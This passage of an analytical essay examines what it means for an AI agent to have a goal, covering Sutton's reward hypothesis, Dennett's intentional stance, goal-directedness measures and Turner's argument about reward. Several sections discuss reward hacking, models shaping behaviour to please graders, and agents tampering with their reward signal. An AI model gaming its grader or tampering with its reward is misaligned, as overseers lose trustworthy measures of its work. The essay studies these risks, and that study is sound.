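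In one way, step 2 leaves out more about the agent than behaviourism did. A behaviourist would watch what an animal does before deciding what its goal is. Under step 2, the reward alone determines the goal, whatever the agent does. The avoider learns which lever gives reward and pulls the other one, yet step 2 implies that its goal is high reward. Step 2 also implies that a brick has this goal if somebody sets up a reward signal for it and records the total.

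Sutton would reject the brick example. Early in the conversation, Hanson asks whether a furnace would be maximising reward if the people in the room praised it for the heat. Sutton answers that keeping a temperature steady and maximising reward are in one sense opposites, because the furnace only has to drive an error to zero and "is told what to do", while a reward maximiser has to work out what to do for itself. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on how the system uses the signal, and step 2 sets no condition on that.

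### What AlphaGo felt

Later Hanson asks, "what did AlphaGo feel when it won the game"? Sutton replies by talking about value functions. In chess, all the rewards are zero until the end, but a player has a sense of doing better or worse throughout. This sense is the value function, a learned prediction of the final reward. "These feel good, these feel bad," Sutton says of its rises and falls. Similarly, a scientist who wins a grant feels good before the grant has made life any easier, because the predicted reward has gone up. Sutton identifies this change with the temporal-difference error, the bracketed part of the learning rule for the five-square game. He thinks dopamine signals the same quantity in the brain.

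Taken seriously, this idea has an odd consequence. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and future rewards are not discounted. If an opponent's blunder raises the predicted result from 0 to 0.6, the prediction error is 0.6. If the prediction has climbed to 0.98 by the last move, the win itself produces an error of only 0.02. So if AlphaGo felt anything, it would have felt it mostly at the blunder and hardly at all when it won.

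Whether the answer reintroduces wanting depends on what Sutton means by "feel". If a good feeling is only a name for a positive error, it doesn't, because the error is just the result of a subtraction, and Hanson's question remains unanswered. If Sutton means it literally, he has added a theory of pleasure, on which a system that computes the error also feels it. Nothing in the six steps supports such a major claim about minds.

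The rest of the exchange doesn't settle which Sutton means. Hanson suggests that a future robot should have a "huge sense of well-being" as its value function rises, and Sutton says, "Yeah, yeah." Hanson then imagines a miserable robot that maximises reward because its masters require it to, and never feels better. Sutton restates the reward hypothesis without saying whether such a robot is possible. By the six steps, the miserable robot would be as intelligent as a happy one with the same scores.

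Sutton returned to the subject in 2023, in a public discussion with the philosopher Julia Haas. Taha reports that the session distinguished reward from pleasure and pain, with the example of an athlete who endures painful training to achieve a later goal. Sutton and Haas disagreed about how reward is related to these feelings. The operational definition doesn't depend on that relationship, since it would work equally well if AlphaGo felt nothing.

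AlphaGo's value function gives it a weaker kind of wanting. The function rates some positions above others, and AlphaGo favours moves that lead to the better ones. If this counts as a preference, then AlphaGo prefers winning. But it does so because of a ranking inside the program, which the reward signal only helped to train.

### Being scored by reward and aiming at it

"The agent's goal is to maximise reward" can mean that people score the agent by its reward, or that the agent aims at reward. Sutton's phrase "ability to maximise reward" fits both meanings. Abel and colleagues quote a line from Sutton and Barto's textbook that clearly goes beyond scoring, describing the agent as "always trying to increase" its reward.

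Scoring an agent takes only a reward function and a record of what happened, whether or not the agent was trying to do anything. Often someone does want something, but it may be only the people involved, who want a clean kitchen and score the robot accordingly. Abel and colleagues note that the theorems about the reward hypothesis treat goals as preferences over outcomes, and they describe those goals as ones that "a designer might conceive of".

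Finding out whether an agent aims at reward takes more than a record of its scores. Suppose we add a lamp and a screen to the five-square game. During training the prize is always at the bottom, the lamp is always lit at the bottom, and the screen correctly shows which end pays. Here is what three different policies would earn, without discounting, during training and in two later tests:

| Policy | Training | Lamp moves to the top | Prize moves to the top |
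|---|---|---|---|
| Always move down | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Move towards the lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the end shown on the screen | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three have perfect scores in training, so we can't tell from the scores which of them, if any, aims at reward. Based on the tests, the screen-reader looks like the best candidate, but it may be aiming at whatever the screen shows. Checking that would require making the screen display the wrong end. Each test rules out some rival explanations and leaves others, because the claim that an agent aims at reward covers situations nobody has tried yet.

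An engineer could define "aims at reward" as "follows the prize when it moves". That would also be an operational definition, but a different one from the score. Bridgman held that two sets of operations strictly define two concepts. He allowed ruler measurements and light-beam measurements to share the name "length" provided that they agreed wherever both could be used. Reward totals and moved-prize tests disagree when an agent that follows the rule "always move down" is given a prize at the top.

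Biology offers an example of the gap between reward and goal. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) mainly objects to combining many objectives into one number, but it also points out that evolution optimises for reproductive fitness while animals don't necessarily represent reproduction as a goal. Animals seek food, water, sex and company, which have tended to lead to offspring. Natural selection in effect scores a squirrel by its descendants, but if the squirrel has a goal when it buries a nut, it is probably to have something to eat.

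Only the claim about scoring is purely operational. The six-step argument requires no other claim, so it succeeds in defining intelligence without desire. But people usually expect to be able to use an agent's goal to predict what it will do in a new situation, and the score isn't enough for that. Someone who knows only that a counter earned 1 in every training game can't predict which way it will go when the prize moves.

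## The view that a goal is a way of predicting behaviour

On this view, a system has a goal when assuming it has one is a good way to predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and his *True Believers* (1981) explains how this method of prediction works and when it fails.

### Predicting a thermostat

Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended. This lets almost anyone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, but the prediction can fail if something, such as extreme cold, stops the clock from working as designed. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe,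 given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees. An observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes whatever its sensor registers. When the sensor reaches 20, the observer predicts that the thermostat will believe the room is warm enough and turn off the boiler. This prediction is correct and requires no knowledge of the wiring. Dennett thinks the method also works, to some extent, on chess computers, clams and even lightning, which an electrician once told him "always wants to find the best way to ground".

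The stance helps to predict a chess computer's moves. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good. An observer who assumes that the computer wants to win can ignore the rest.

But if something had a goal whenever assuming one correctly predicted its behaviour, everything would have goals. Dennett imagines that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put, which is what it does. Dennett rules the lectern out because we already knew it would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

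According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". The thermostat barely qualifies. It has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism could be attached to other parts to control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose an engineer adds an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. The device is now much harder to use for anything except heating, and there is more reason to say that its internal states are about the room's temperature. Dennett's criterion concerns behaviour, but only a system with a complicated internal structure can meet it in more than a trivial way.

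### The homeowner and the repairman

Sutton applied this idea to McCarthy's definition of intelligence in a 2016 essay, *The Definition of Intelligence*, and a 2020 commentary, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*. He argues that having a goal depends on the relationship between the system and an observer, and is "not really a property of the system itself". In his view, a system achieves goals if it is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms".

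A homeowner understands a thermostat best as something that keeps the temperature constant, so it has that goal for the homeowner but not for a repairman, who has to think about its mechanism. Similarly, someone who keeps losing to a chess program does well to think of it as trying to checkmate them. Its programmer may know that it doesn't look very far ahead, and can use that to beat it.

This seems to conflict with Sutton's reward hypothesis, since a thermostat receives no reward. The two are easier to reconcile if both are about useful descriptions, and in a list of principles that includes the hypothesis, Sutton explains that "is" can be read as "is well thought of as". They can still lead to different answers in particular cases. An observer who wants to predict which lever the avoider will pull should assume that it seeks low reward, whatever the engineer's signal implies.

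If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, Sutton's version has the odd consequence that whether a system is intelligent depends on who is observing it. The chess program has a goal for its opponent but not for its programmer, so it would be intelligent only for the opponent. Sutton doesn't mind that there is no absolute test for "true intelligence", but Dennett thinks it would be intolerable for something to be a believer to one observer but not to a cleverer one.

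To explain why, Dennett imagines Martians whose physics is so good that they can predict everything on Wall Street particle by particle. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But if that is all they see, they miss that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett calls this a real pattern, which exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions. By the same reasoning, the thermostat's modest pattern still exists when the repairman opens the case. Dennett's version is the better basis for a definition of intelligence, because a ranking of machines shouldn't depend on how much the reader knows about electronics.

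Neither version requires anyone to decide whether a machine feels anything. Dennett still holds that a chess program we can reliably predict in this way wants to win, because he thinks that is all wanting amounts to. Someone who thinks wanting takes more can make the same predictions and call winning the program's goal, but leave open whether the program wants to win.

### Photocopiers and new names

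Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this approach to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They begin with the opposing idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own.

A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because its author did, even if the wind blew the page into the machine. New sentences can also inherit their meaning from people. If a simple program that swaps names turned "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", the result would be false but meaningful, because people supplied both the words and the grammar.

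It is harder to explain how new names refer to things. Suppose a model draws a figure that nobody has drawn before and makes up a name for it. Nothing in the training data connects the name to the figure, so the training data can't explain why the name refers to it. An obvious explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to the figure.

Interpretationism, the family of theories that includes Dennett's, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if interpretationism is true, the new names are evidence that language models have these attitudes. The attitudes can rest on patterns in a model's overall behaviour, even if no particular neuron corresponds to an intention, and the model doesn't have to be conscious or even intelligent. Their conclusion also depends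 on what counts as explaining behaviour "well", since a rival explanation without intentions might do just as well.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour by how probable each is. A "device" explanation is a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs. An "agent" explanation consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for achieving it.

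A falling stone is better explained as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would mean listing a huge number of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

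Their test has four steps:

1. Record what the system observes and does.
2. Calculate how probable those actions would be under each possible device, and take a weighted average, D.
3. Do the same for each possible goal, allowing for some mistakes, to get A.
4. Start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule, so that the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it. That gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible devices. An agent's goal was to reach one of the four balloons. The numbers below are negative logarithms of D and A, so the explanation with the lower number is better.

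| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight route, the difference was 6.85. Since e^6.85 is about 940, the odds were about 940 to 1 that the triangle was an agent. When it ran in circles, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. The slow route still counted as an agent's behaviour, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

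Orseau and colleagues argue that the wall-follower need not be described as wanting to avoid walls, because "turn when there is a wall in front" is a simple explanation of its behaviour without any intentions. That is plausible, but the comparison was slightly unfair because avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals it included.

The choice of possible goals also mattered when the triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to another. When an agent could have only one fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.14, worse than the device explanation's 64.49 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, the agent explanation scored 30.30 for the same path, much better than the device explanation. They accept that the result depends on such choices, and call it a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

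### How much does the mouse want the cheese?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how goal-directed a system is, rather than classifying it as goal-directed or not. In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right.

To measure how far the mouse's behaviour is directed at the cheese, they first assign a utility of +1 to getting it and −1 to missing it. They then describe how a mouse with that goal would behave at every level of competence. At each level they choose the most random behaviour that would achieve it, to avoid building in any other assumptions. For this mouse, the result is:

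P(moves towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

When β is 0, the modelled mouse chooses by coin toss, and when β is large, it almost always goes to the cheese. The measure uses the β that best predicts the real mouse's moves. It is the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to those moves, minus the same average for coin-tossing.

If the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2 (about 0.69), which predicts exactly that rate.

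Average for the prediction: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Average for a coin toss: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

Goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time and scores 0, even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable. It would score 0.69 for the goal of ending up on the left. The lectern scores 0 for every goal because it can do only one thing.

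A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such scores could be given a minus sign, but they leave it out because they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident. The avoider therefore gets credit under their measure that it did not get under Legg and Hutter's formula. The wall-painter could also get a high score if somebody chose to measure the colour of the walls.

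When researchers don't know the goal, they can search a whole class of utility functions for the one that predicts best. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a windy grid with a cliff along the top, using policies that were optimal for reaching a target area. When they widened the target from one square to four, the score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because many policies succeed at an easy task, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. (These scores are higher than the mouse's because they add up over many decisions.) The score for the best goal the search found stayed between 32 and 36. The policies were heading for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted them better.

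### Every policy maximises something

Searching for a utility function that fits invites an objection, which is that one always exists. Take any fixed policy π, however pointless, and define a reward like this:

R(s, a) = +1 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise

The policy earns +1 at every step, which is the most any policy can earn. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return over an endless run is 10, and changing only the first move would reduce that to 8. So the triangle that runs in circles perfectly maximises the reward for running in circles, and the lectern perfectly maximises the reward for staying put. A policy that tosses coins is also optimal if every action earns the same reward. If maximising some reward were enough for having a goal, everything would have one, and we would learn nothing about a system by attributing a goal to it.

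The usual reply is that a goal must compress or predict behaviour better than a plain description does. The invented reward can't do this because it contains the whole policy. One of the triangle's device rules takes 48 bits to write down, 2 for each of the 24 situations. The reward for obeying that rule takes the same 48 bits plus the formula, and it predicts nothing more than the rule does. Naming one of four balloons takes only 2 bits. Together with a map and a route-finding program, those 2 bits predict the triangle's moves from every square, even if someone moves a wall. The lectern fails for the same reason as the invented reward, since its supposed desires only restate what it does.

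MacDermott and colleagues suggest building this reply into a measure either by penalising complicated utility functions or by leaving the system's own actions out of the outcomes that its goal can be about. They use the second method, which excludes the invented reward because that reward depends only on whether the action matches the policy. The choice of outcomes then becomes very important. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, so they warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative, and experiments on language models have to look for outcomes beyond the text.

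A penalty for complexity also has a weakness, because the route-finding program adds complexity of its own. If a device can be any program, it can be the route-finder with the name of the balloon written into it. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device therefore never adds more than a fixed amount to the length of the description, and they suggest counting computing time as well as length. Whether the goal is the simpler explanation depends partly on what the observer can assume without counting it as complexity.

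A goal can also group behaviours that share no single mechanism. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives the example of an animal that looks for food in many different ways, in response to many sights and smells. Probably no single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and nothing else, but "it wants food" does. By this standard, the case for saying that an ordinary thermostat has a goal is much weaker, because one sensor and one switch explain everything it does.

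### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score like the mouse's 0.19 measures how well a system fits a particular formal model, not a property of the system itself.

In some of their examples, behaviour gives no evidence about goals. If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good, so an observer can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A defender can answer these cases fairly easily. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score may mean a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals, and an experimenter can move the mouse to a more informative grid.

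The exact goal is harder to identify. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether it would settle for cream cheese, or even for the legal rights to the cheese. Experiments can rule out some of these descriptions, but others always remain. Dennett can accept this because he thinks two interpretations may be equally good, with no fact about which is right. He also thinks there is a fact about whether this has happened in a particular case.

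Other agents cause a different problem. Suppose two mice are competing for the same cheese, and one of them moves away from it. It may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing, and the other mouse's best move depends on which is true. MacDermott and colleagues' method models a single agent in an environment that doesn't try to outguess it. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the game-theoretic alternatives become unmanageable, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit for AI systems that deal with people and with one another. But being hard to compute doesn't make a goal depend on the observer, just as it doesn't make the weather depend on the observer.

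Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence about agents, since these networks only sorted points and had no environment to act on. It may even support behavioural tests, because giving each network a few points to sort would probably have shown which task it had learned.

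A defender's best answer is that a measurement can be relative without being subjective. A passenger on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to the seat, but once the reference point is fixed, the speed isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, once researchers have chosen the grid, the outcome and the set of possible goals, everyone who does the calculation gets 0.19. Dennett makes the same distinction when he writes that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but the facts about its success are "perfectly objective".

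Rajcic and Søgaard can fairly reply that nothing in the mouse determines which grid, outcome or set of goals to use. They are open to treating the measures as useful heuristics, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. The remaining disagreement matters most to people who think of a goal as something inside the system that causes its behaviour, because a good prediction doesn't establish that such a cause exists.

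It also matters for safety, where the important predictions are often about untested situations. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the conditions in which they measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. In the five-square game, too, "it wants to reach the bottom" fitted all three policies until the lamp or the prize moved. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing a system's environment and observing what it does. They also thought that reverse-engineering the algorithm inside a network could reveal goals that hold up better in new conditions, though they considered that research to be at an early stage.

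## The view that a goal is a state inside the agent

A goal can explain what a system does, as well as predict it, only if the goal helps cause the behaviour. On this view, a goal is a state inside the agent that represents an outcome and steers the agent's choices towards it. Training on reward can produce such a state, but the outcome it represents needn't have anything to do with reward. It could be a clean floor, a won game or something nobody intended.

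### Two levers and one update

The case for this view starts with what reward does to a network during training. Take a very small network that chooses between two levers. It has no inputs, and its only adjustable parts are two scores, L for the left lever and R for the right. The probability that it pulls left is:

P(left) = e^L / (e^L + e^R)

Both scores start at 0, so each lever has a probability of 0.5. Policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, adjust such a network directly to make rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the training program changes both scores after every pull:

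Score of the lever pulled: add η × reward × (1 − its probability)

Score of the other lever: subtract η × reward × its probability

Suppose the learning rate η is 1, and the network pulls left and receives a reward of 1. L rises from 0 to 0.5 and R falls from 0 to −0.5. The probability of pulling left is now e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.73. A second rewarded pull to the left would raise it to about 0.82, while a reward of 0 would leave L and R unchanged.

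The reward appears in this calculation only as a multiplier. The training program uses it, but the network never receives it as an input, and neither score refers to it. If both levers gave a reward of 1, the first pull of the left lever would still raise the probability of choosing left to 0.73, even though left was no better than right.

A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion, describes what happens if someone trains a network like this to pull left and then moves the reward to the other lever. If training has stopped, the network keeps pulling left and gets no reward. If training continues, it switches, but slowly, because under the rule above an unrewarded pull doesn't change the network. A network that pulls left 99% of the time needs about 100 pulls, on average, before it first tries the rewarded lever.

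### Turner's two claims

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner drew a general lesson from this mechanism in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which is mainly about policy-gradient training. The essay makes two separate claims:

1. Deep reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents that value the reward signal for its own sake, above everything else.
2. A reward function doesn't state how good outcomes are, and it doesn't automatically describe what the trained agent values. Reward changes the network so that some kinds of action become more likely in some kinds of situation.

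The first claim is a prediction, and the second is about what reward is. The second could be right even if the first is wrong, because an agent that valued reward would still have come to value it through updates like the one above.

Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is mostly processing trash, bins and the position of its arm, so the updates strengthen whatever connects these to putting trash away. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but this would train it to press buttons, and less trash would end up in the bin. A robot that cares about putting trash away therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

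One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training favours reaching red objects as much as seeking reward. Another objection is that some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward eventually. The proofs rely on thorough exploration, but a real robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Turner points out that if the guarantee applied to people, everyone would eventually cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

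These replies show that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. Graders make mistakes, and where they do, a policy that works out what the grader will reward scores higher than one that just does the task, so training favours the reward-seeking policy instead of favouring both equally.

### Agents that predict reward

Designers build some agents to use reward in making decisions. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, always takes the action with the highest predicted total reward, and Turner agrees that it would seek reward. AlphaGo is a less clear case. It searched ahead through possible moves and rated the resulting positions partly with its learned value function and partly by playing quick simulated games to the end. Another contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* concludes that a system like this optimises a combination of predicted and actual reward.

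The two parts of the combination could favour different outcomes. If a programmer reversed the scoring, so that the loser of a game earned 1 and the winner −1, the simulated games would reflect the change immediately. The value function would still favour the old winning positions until somebody retrained it. *Reward Function Design* makes the same point about systems that learn a policy and a value function together. Their far-sighted plans generally depend on the value function, which departs from the true reward in unfamiliar situations. A planner may therefore aim at an out-of-date estimate of reward.

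An agent can also learn to track reward without a designer building this in. The contributor who described the swapped levers then gives the network a memory and a record of its past rewards, keeping the training rule the same. When the payouts swap after training, with the weights frozen, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes to the other one. So a rule that only strengthens past actions can produce a system that responds to reward as it comes in. The contributor adds that a one-line program that changes levers when recent rewards have been too low could replace the network. Such a short program probably does not have reward as its goal, even though its behaviour depends on reward.

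Language models are a harder case for Turner because their pre-training text describes reward models, human raters and common safety tests, so they learn about reward before they are trained with it. *Demand characteristics* argues that a model can use this knowledge to reason about what its training rewards, and that reinforcement learning will strengthen this reasoning if it leads to high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, later in training, one model's behaviour depended more on its beliefs about its grader.

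The 2022 essay argued that agents wouldn't think about reward early enough in training for the habit to take hold. Turner withdrew that argument in a follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did before, though he stands by both of the original claims. The follow-up also distinguishes two things that people call reward hacking: finding an unintended way to do well, and caring about the reward itself. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code has done the first, but this doesn't show that it cares about the reward. If it did, it would prefer a higher reward with the task unfinished to a finished task with no reward.

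### Berries and a button

Part of the confusion may come from expecting reward to fill two roles. In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what in a human being corresponds to the reward in a learning algorithm. It would have to provide the signals that update the learner, so it should be something simple and innate, such as the body's response to sugar. It would also have to be what a person is ultimately trying to get.

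It is hard to find anything that does both. If reward is the innate signal, then science and love are only ways of getting more of it, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it. The main alternative is that reward is achieving goals a person has acquired, such as proving a famous conjecture. De Font-Reaulx associates this idea with Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?*, which discusses theories in which animals keep track of their current and desired internal states. But people presumably learn goals like proving a conjecture, and a reinforcement learner needs a target before it can learn anything.

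De Font-Reaulx proposes that the mind represents and tries to maximise a quantity called basic value, and that reward signals are evidence about this quantity rather than the target itself. Similarly, light on the retina is evidence of how far away a tree is, but the person sees the tree's distance, not the state of the retina. Other evidence can also change what someone wants. A person may want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having tasted it. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* makes a similar proposal, comparing reward signals to the screen through which viewers learn about a fictional character.

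A small calculation shows what this implies for an agent with a reward button. Suppose the agent gives a 50% chance that a certain kind of berry is good for it. Good berries taste sweet 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. If it eats one and tastes sweetness, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the berries are good:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Now suppose a button makes every berry taste sweet. If the agent presses it before eating, sweetness was certain whether the berries were good or bad:

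(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The agent has learned nothing about the berries. An agent whose target is the sweet signal should press the button all day, but one whose target is good food has no reason to press it, just as someone who wants a warm room has no reason to hold a match under the thermometer. De Font-Reaulx compares the artificial signal to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source, and concludes that a rational agent of the second kind wouldn't "wirehead", or trigger its own reward directly.

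This conclusion assumes, at a minimum, that the agent knows what the button does and allows for its effect. A simple temporal-difference learner can't allow for the effect, because it treats every signal as correct. With η = 0.5, its estimate of the value of pressing the button would rise from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, as it would for any other rewarding action. De Font-Reaulx shows that such a learner can find the right values, but only if the signals are correct on average. If the true target is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar, the learner will learn the wrong values.

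The agent also needs the right prior beliefs about its target. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that must work out what its reward refers to. It may conclude that people wanted the reward itself to be sent, and no observation can refute this. Every sweet berry fits "sweetness is the target" at least as well as "good food is the target". The agent will therefore refuse the button only if it gave the sweetness hypothesis little weight to begin with. Evolution may have given people this prior, but designers would have to build it into an AI system. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, describe designs meant to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward.

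De Font-Reaulx doesn't claim that basic value exists anywhere outside the mind. A man called Kurt might organise his whole life around becoming holy, and his idea of holiness would explain what he does even if nothing in the world is holy. Something is Kurt's target because of the part it plays in his thinking.

### What training leaves behind

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, derives goals from a system's history. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in the past. A heart can therefore perform its function well or badly, but it doesn't have goals. Training gives parts of a neural network functions in a similar way, by preserving combinations of weights that have the right effects and altering the others.

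Butlin thinks that having a goal requires a more specific kind of history, and contrasts two systems. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures by comparing its answers with the correct labels. Its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could never learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Butlin concludes that it has the function of classifying images but no goal. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the score, and its moves changed what appeared on the screen next. Its learning rule passed credit back to earlier moves, as in the five-square game, so it could learn to make a move that earned no points until later. Butlin calls a system an agent with a goal if it learned to produce its outputs through a process that responds to their later effects and tends to increase reward over a whole episode.

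Under this test, the network with two levers generally wouldn't have a goal, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. A robot programmed by hand to get through a maze wouldn't have one either, because it didn't learn. DQN keeps its goal after engineers freeze its weights, since its moves still result from the same training. But a second network trained to copy DQN's moves from examples would have no goal, even if it played identically. Butlin also concludes that language models that have only learned to predict text have no goals.

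So two machines could in principle be identical in every part, and only one of them would have a goal. An account of why a machine exists in its present form can reasonably depend on its past, as it does with hearts. But such an account is less useful to an engineer who wants to know what the finished machine will do, because the difference in history doesn't affect what the machine does next. Butlin acknowledges that the account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. It also doesn't require DQN to contain anything that represents a high score.

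### Changing the target

For a goal to be a state inside the agent, three things would have to be true:

1. Something in the system stands for an outcome, such as a clean floor.
2. The system uses it to choose, picking actions because it predicts that they will lead to that outcome.
3. Changing that state, and nothing else, redirects the system's behaviour towards a different outcome, including in situations that were not part of its training.

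Two players of the five-square game show what the third condition adds. Both take the counter to the bottom from every square. The first has a map of the column and a stored target, "bottom", and works out a route. If an engineer overwrites "bottom" with "top", this player takes the counter to the top from every square.

The second player has only its table of learned values: 1, 0.9 and 0.81, going up from the square next to the prize. The engineer tries to send it upwards by changing 0.81 to 2. The counter now moves up from the centre, but from the square above it moves back down, because the table still gives a higher value for that direction than for the top. It goes back and forth between the two squares forever. The player uses the table to choose its moves, but the table has no entry that an engineer could change to give the player a different destination.

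A thermostat is hard to classify. Turning the dial from 20 to 22 changes the temperature it brings about, and the setting arguably represents that temperature. But an ordinary thermostat compares the room with the setting without predicting what the boiler will do, so whether it has an inner goal depends on how strictly we read "predicts" in the second condition.

Researchers can't overwrite one word in a large language model, but they can change what it believes. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If a model is trying to please its grader, the two copies should write different code. The training changes a model's belief about how to get approval without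 changing the suspected target, approval itself. A difference between the copies is good evidence that beliefs about the grader guide the model's choices. It doesn't show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other objective, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both.

A system might have goals even if we can't find a stored target inside it. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that an agent's values include more than its explicit representations of value or reward. Someone who never thinks of cheating at cards may value honesty, even though they have never weighed cheating against playing fair.

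### The problem or the solution?

Someone who defines goals operationally can reply that this confuses the problem with the solution, a distinction Sutton draws. The reward sets the problem, as a marking scheme does for an exam, while the stored target, the table of values and the robot's concern for trash are parts of solutions.

This reply is strong when the aim is to compare learning methods. If every agent's goal were whatever state had formed inside it, the seeker and the avoider would be judged by different standards, and nobody could say which had done better. A training method that produced agents with very easy goals would look very successful.

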